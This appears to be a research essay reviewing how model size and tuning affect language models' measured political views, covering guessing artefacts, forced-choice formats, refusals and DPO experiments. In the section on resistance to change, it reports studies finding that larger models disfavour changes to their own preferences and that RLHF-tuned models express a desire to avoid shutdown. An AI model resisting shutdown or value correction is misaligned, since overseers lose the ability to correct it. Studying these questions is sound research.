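A small model can look moderate just because it guesses. Suppose two models would each give the left-leaning answer to 80% of the political questions they understand. The large one understands 90% of the questions, the small one understands 30%, and both toss a coin on the rest. Their shares of left-leaning answers are

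$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 77\%$$

$$0.3 \times 80\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 59\%$$

The small model looks close to the centre, although its views are the same as the large model's. Guessing can also make tuning appear to change a model's views. If tuning enabled the small model to understand 90% of the questions, its score would move 18 points to the left without any change in its views.

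Asking each question twice would show how often a model guesses. If a model always repeats its answer to a question it understands, the large model will give the same answer both times for 95% of questions and the small one for 65%. An agreement rate of $a$ means that the model understood a share $2a - 1$ of the questions, which is 30% for the small model. Dividing its 9-point lean by 0.3 gives its true lean of 30 points.

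Guessing fits Exler and colleagues' English results for Llama 3 surprisingly well. Neither Llama 3 model answered "Neutral" in English, so a guess would have a 50% chance of matching a party with a firm position. The table includes a hypothetical model that copies the 70-billion-parameter model on half of the statements, roughly the share that fits best, and guesses on the rest.

| Party | Llama 3, 70B | Half copied, half guessed | Llama 3, 8B |
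|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke (left) | 79% | 64% | 63% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| Greens (centre-left) | 70% | 60% | 62% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| AfD (far right) | 25% | 38% | 38% |

The fit is worse in German, where the same mixture would match the SPD on 58% of statements but the real 8-billion-parameter model matched it on 70%. A small model with firm but different opinions could also produce the results in the last column. Exler and colleagues used one wording per language, so their data can't show whether an answer was a guess or an opinion.

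### Base models in the middle

The best-known comparison of base and tuned models, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, has the same problem. It used 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys and scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched each group's, with 1 for a perfect match. The score for liberals minus the score for conservatives gives a rough measure of political lean. The table gives this difference for OpenAI's ada, the smallest model in the study, and the much larger davinci.

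| Model | Base | First tuned version | Third tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | −0.012 | −0.011 | none |
| davinci | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.038 |

The study measures a starting level and the combined effect of all later training, so it does not show whether the effect of preference tuning alone depends on model size. Only the larger model, davinci, moved, and its first tuned version moved by just 0.007. The clear shift came in a later version that has no ada counterpart.

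The starting level may itself be an artefact. The base models best matched moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) surveyed 43 models of 110 million to 175 billion parameters and found that the small ones had a particularly strong tendency to pick whichever answer was labelled A. They also found that base models of every size spread their answers almost evenly when the results were averaged over different orders of the options. Such a model will best match whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers, which in the Pew surveys are these same four groups.

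Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift after tuning could also be an artefact. That seems less likely for the third tuned davinci model. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it tended to match the most common view among liberals and moderates. A preference for certain answer letters would not by itself produce that match.

Instruction tuning clearly moved answers closer to US census data only in the largest models, which is one hint that its effect depends on model size. But the census questions cover facts such as health insurance, so this is weak evidence about opinions.

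### Consistent preferences and resistance to change

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied whether a model's preferences fit together, which is a separate matter from which way they lean. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had chat models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". Their main list of models runs from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They then gave each outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen so that

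$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

came as close as possible to the model's choices, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The rate was below 1% in the largest.

Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The decline in cycles is therefore partly a decline in guessing, which supports the explanation that small models' averages are moderate because they guess. However, a 50–50 split can also mean indifference. Some models always chose "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference, and Mazeika and colleagues got a better fit by averaging over both orders of the options and treating the result as indifference.

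Most models had similar, left-leaning preferences when scored on 150 US policy proposals. Over the general set of outcomes, more capable models agreed with one another more. Noise could explain some of that. If noise makes up half the variance in each of two models' scores, the scores will correlate at only 0.5 even if the models' underlying preferences are identical.

The same study also measured how models rate futures in which their own preference between two outcomes has reversed. Larger models rated reversals of their strong preferences lower, which suggests that they are less willing to have their values changed. Noise would weaken this pattern in small models, so again some of the trend may come from larger models giving clearer answers. The choices were also hypothetical, and Mazeika and colleagues say that they don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

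This test included no direct questions about being shut down. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic did ask models about shutdown, and reported that RLHF made them express a greater desire to avoid it. They also reported that larger models expressed a greater desire to preserve their goals. These are separate trends for tuning and size, so they don't show whether RLHF has a stronger effect on larger models.

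### Answer formats and refusals

Models gain the ability to follow an answer format through tuning as well as size. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), the pretrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gave usable answers to only 19 of 120 items. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put yes-or-no political questions to base and tuned Llama 3.1 models, and had to exclude the probability assigned to other words, such as "I".

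Many studies discard the probability a model gives to anything other than the answer options and rescale the rest. Suppose a base model gives "A" a probability of 1%, "B" 0.5%, and everything else 98.5%. After rescaling, it appears to favour "A" by two to one, although it would rarely give either answer. If tuning then teaches the model to answer with a letter, the measured opinion may change a lot for reasons unrelated to politics.

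Refusals also make stated views harder to compare. Tuned models refused as little as 1–2% of the time in the multiple-choice format of *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, but in free text a refusal can pass for a neutral opinion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that developers use for supervised fine-tuning, and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A larger model that refuses less could therefore look more partisan without having changed its views.

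### Forced choices and free text

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models' answers to a popular political test changed when the models weren't forced to pick an option, when the instructions forced them in a different way, and when the questions were paraphrased. The models' open-ended answers were different again. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choices on grounds of cost, because its design needs millions of responses, and cites evidence that models lean in the same direction across different tests.

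The direction of the lean seems fairly robust. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which scored role-play over several turns, seven of eight models leaned left. The size of the lean is much less certain, and a small model's questionnaire answers may predict what it would say in conversation less well than a large model's do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, larger models more often named the option they had valued most in forced choices, and the largest did so more than 60% of the time.

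### Stated views during tuning

Bhatia and colleagues came closest to running the experiment needed to answer this question. They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a method related to DPO. At each checkpoint, the models wrote free-text answers to 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

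Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stated views quickly and often by a lot. On WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues say that preference tuning on two standard datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance, but this slightly overstates their results. On one of those datasets, support for climate action rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 under SimPO.

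They also built preference data in which the two answers in each pair took opposite stances. PPO still had little effect unless they weakened the KL penalty, but DPO could change views dramatically. The table shows how many percentage points DPO added to the stance that the data favoured.

| Favoured stance | Llama 3, 3B | Qwen 3, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| For abortion | 84 | 85 |
| Against abortion | 90 | 62 |
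| For immigration | 53 | 56 |
| Against immigration | 46 | 16 |
| For climate action | 44 | 37 |
| Against climate action | 57 | 8 |

These two models are almost the same size and were tuned with the same supervised and preference data, yet their shifts differ by as much as 49 points. Someone comparing released models from different families could easily mistake a difference like that for an effect of size.

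Two other studies followed OLMo 3 models through each training stage, but each study covered only one model size. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model's bias toward harmless options stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning, then rose sharply at the DPO stage. In a reasoning model of the same size, whose DPO data ranked reasoning instead of chat answers, the bias stayed near its starting level. So preference tuning can introduce a preference that supervised tuning did not, depending on the data.

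In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. The share of prompts on which it kept repeating one answer rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after the final stage. Most of the added repetition disappeared when the researchers placed the same choice in an everyday scenario. If political answers behave similarly, a questionnaire with one fixed wording will exaggerate how much tuning has changed a model's views.

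A political lean could come from the training data. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 3 to 1 in OLMo 2's main pretraining data, 12 to 1 in its supervised data and 6 to 1 in its DPO data. But these counts don't show which DPO answers raters preferred.

There is very little evidence on how policy size and the amount of preference tuning interact. Bhatia and colleagues varied both, but their models span only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their analysis compares algorithms and datasets, not sizes. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) varies the amount of tuning more systematically, using four strengths of DPO with three checkpoints each, but only on one model, GPT-4.1 mini. It is therefore unknown whether the same amount of preference tuning changes a large policy's stated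 views more than a small one's. Testing the same range of tuning amounts on several sizes from one model family would begin to answer this, if the researchers also repeated each question in different orders to measure guessing.
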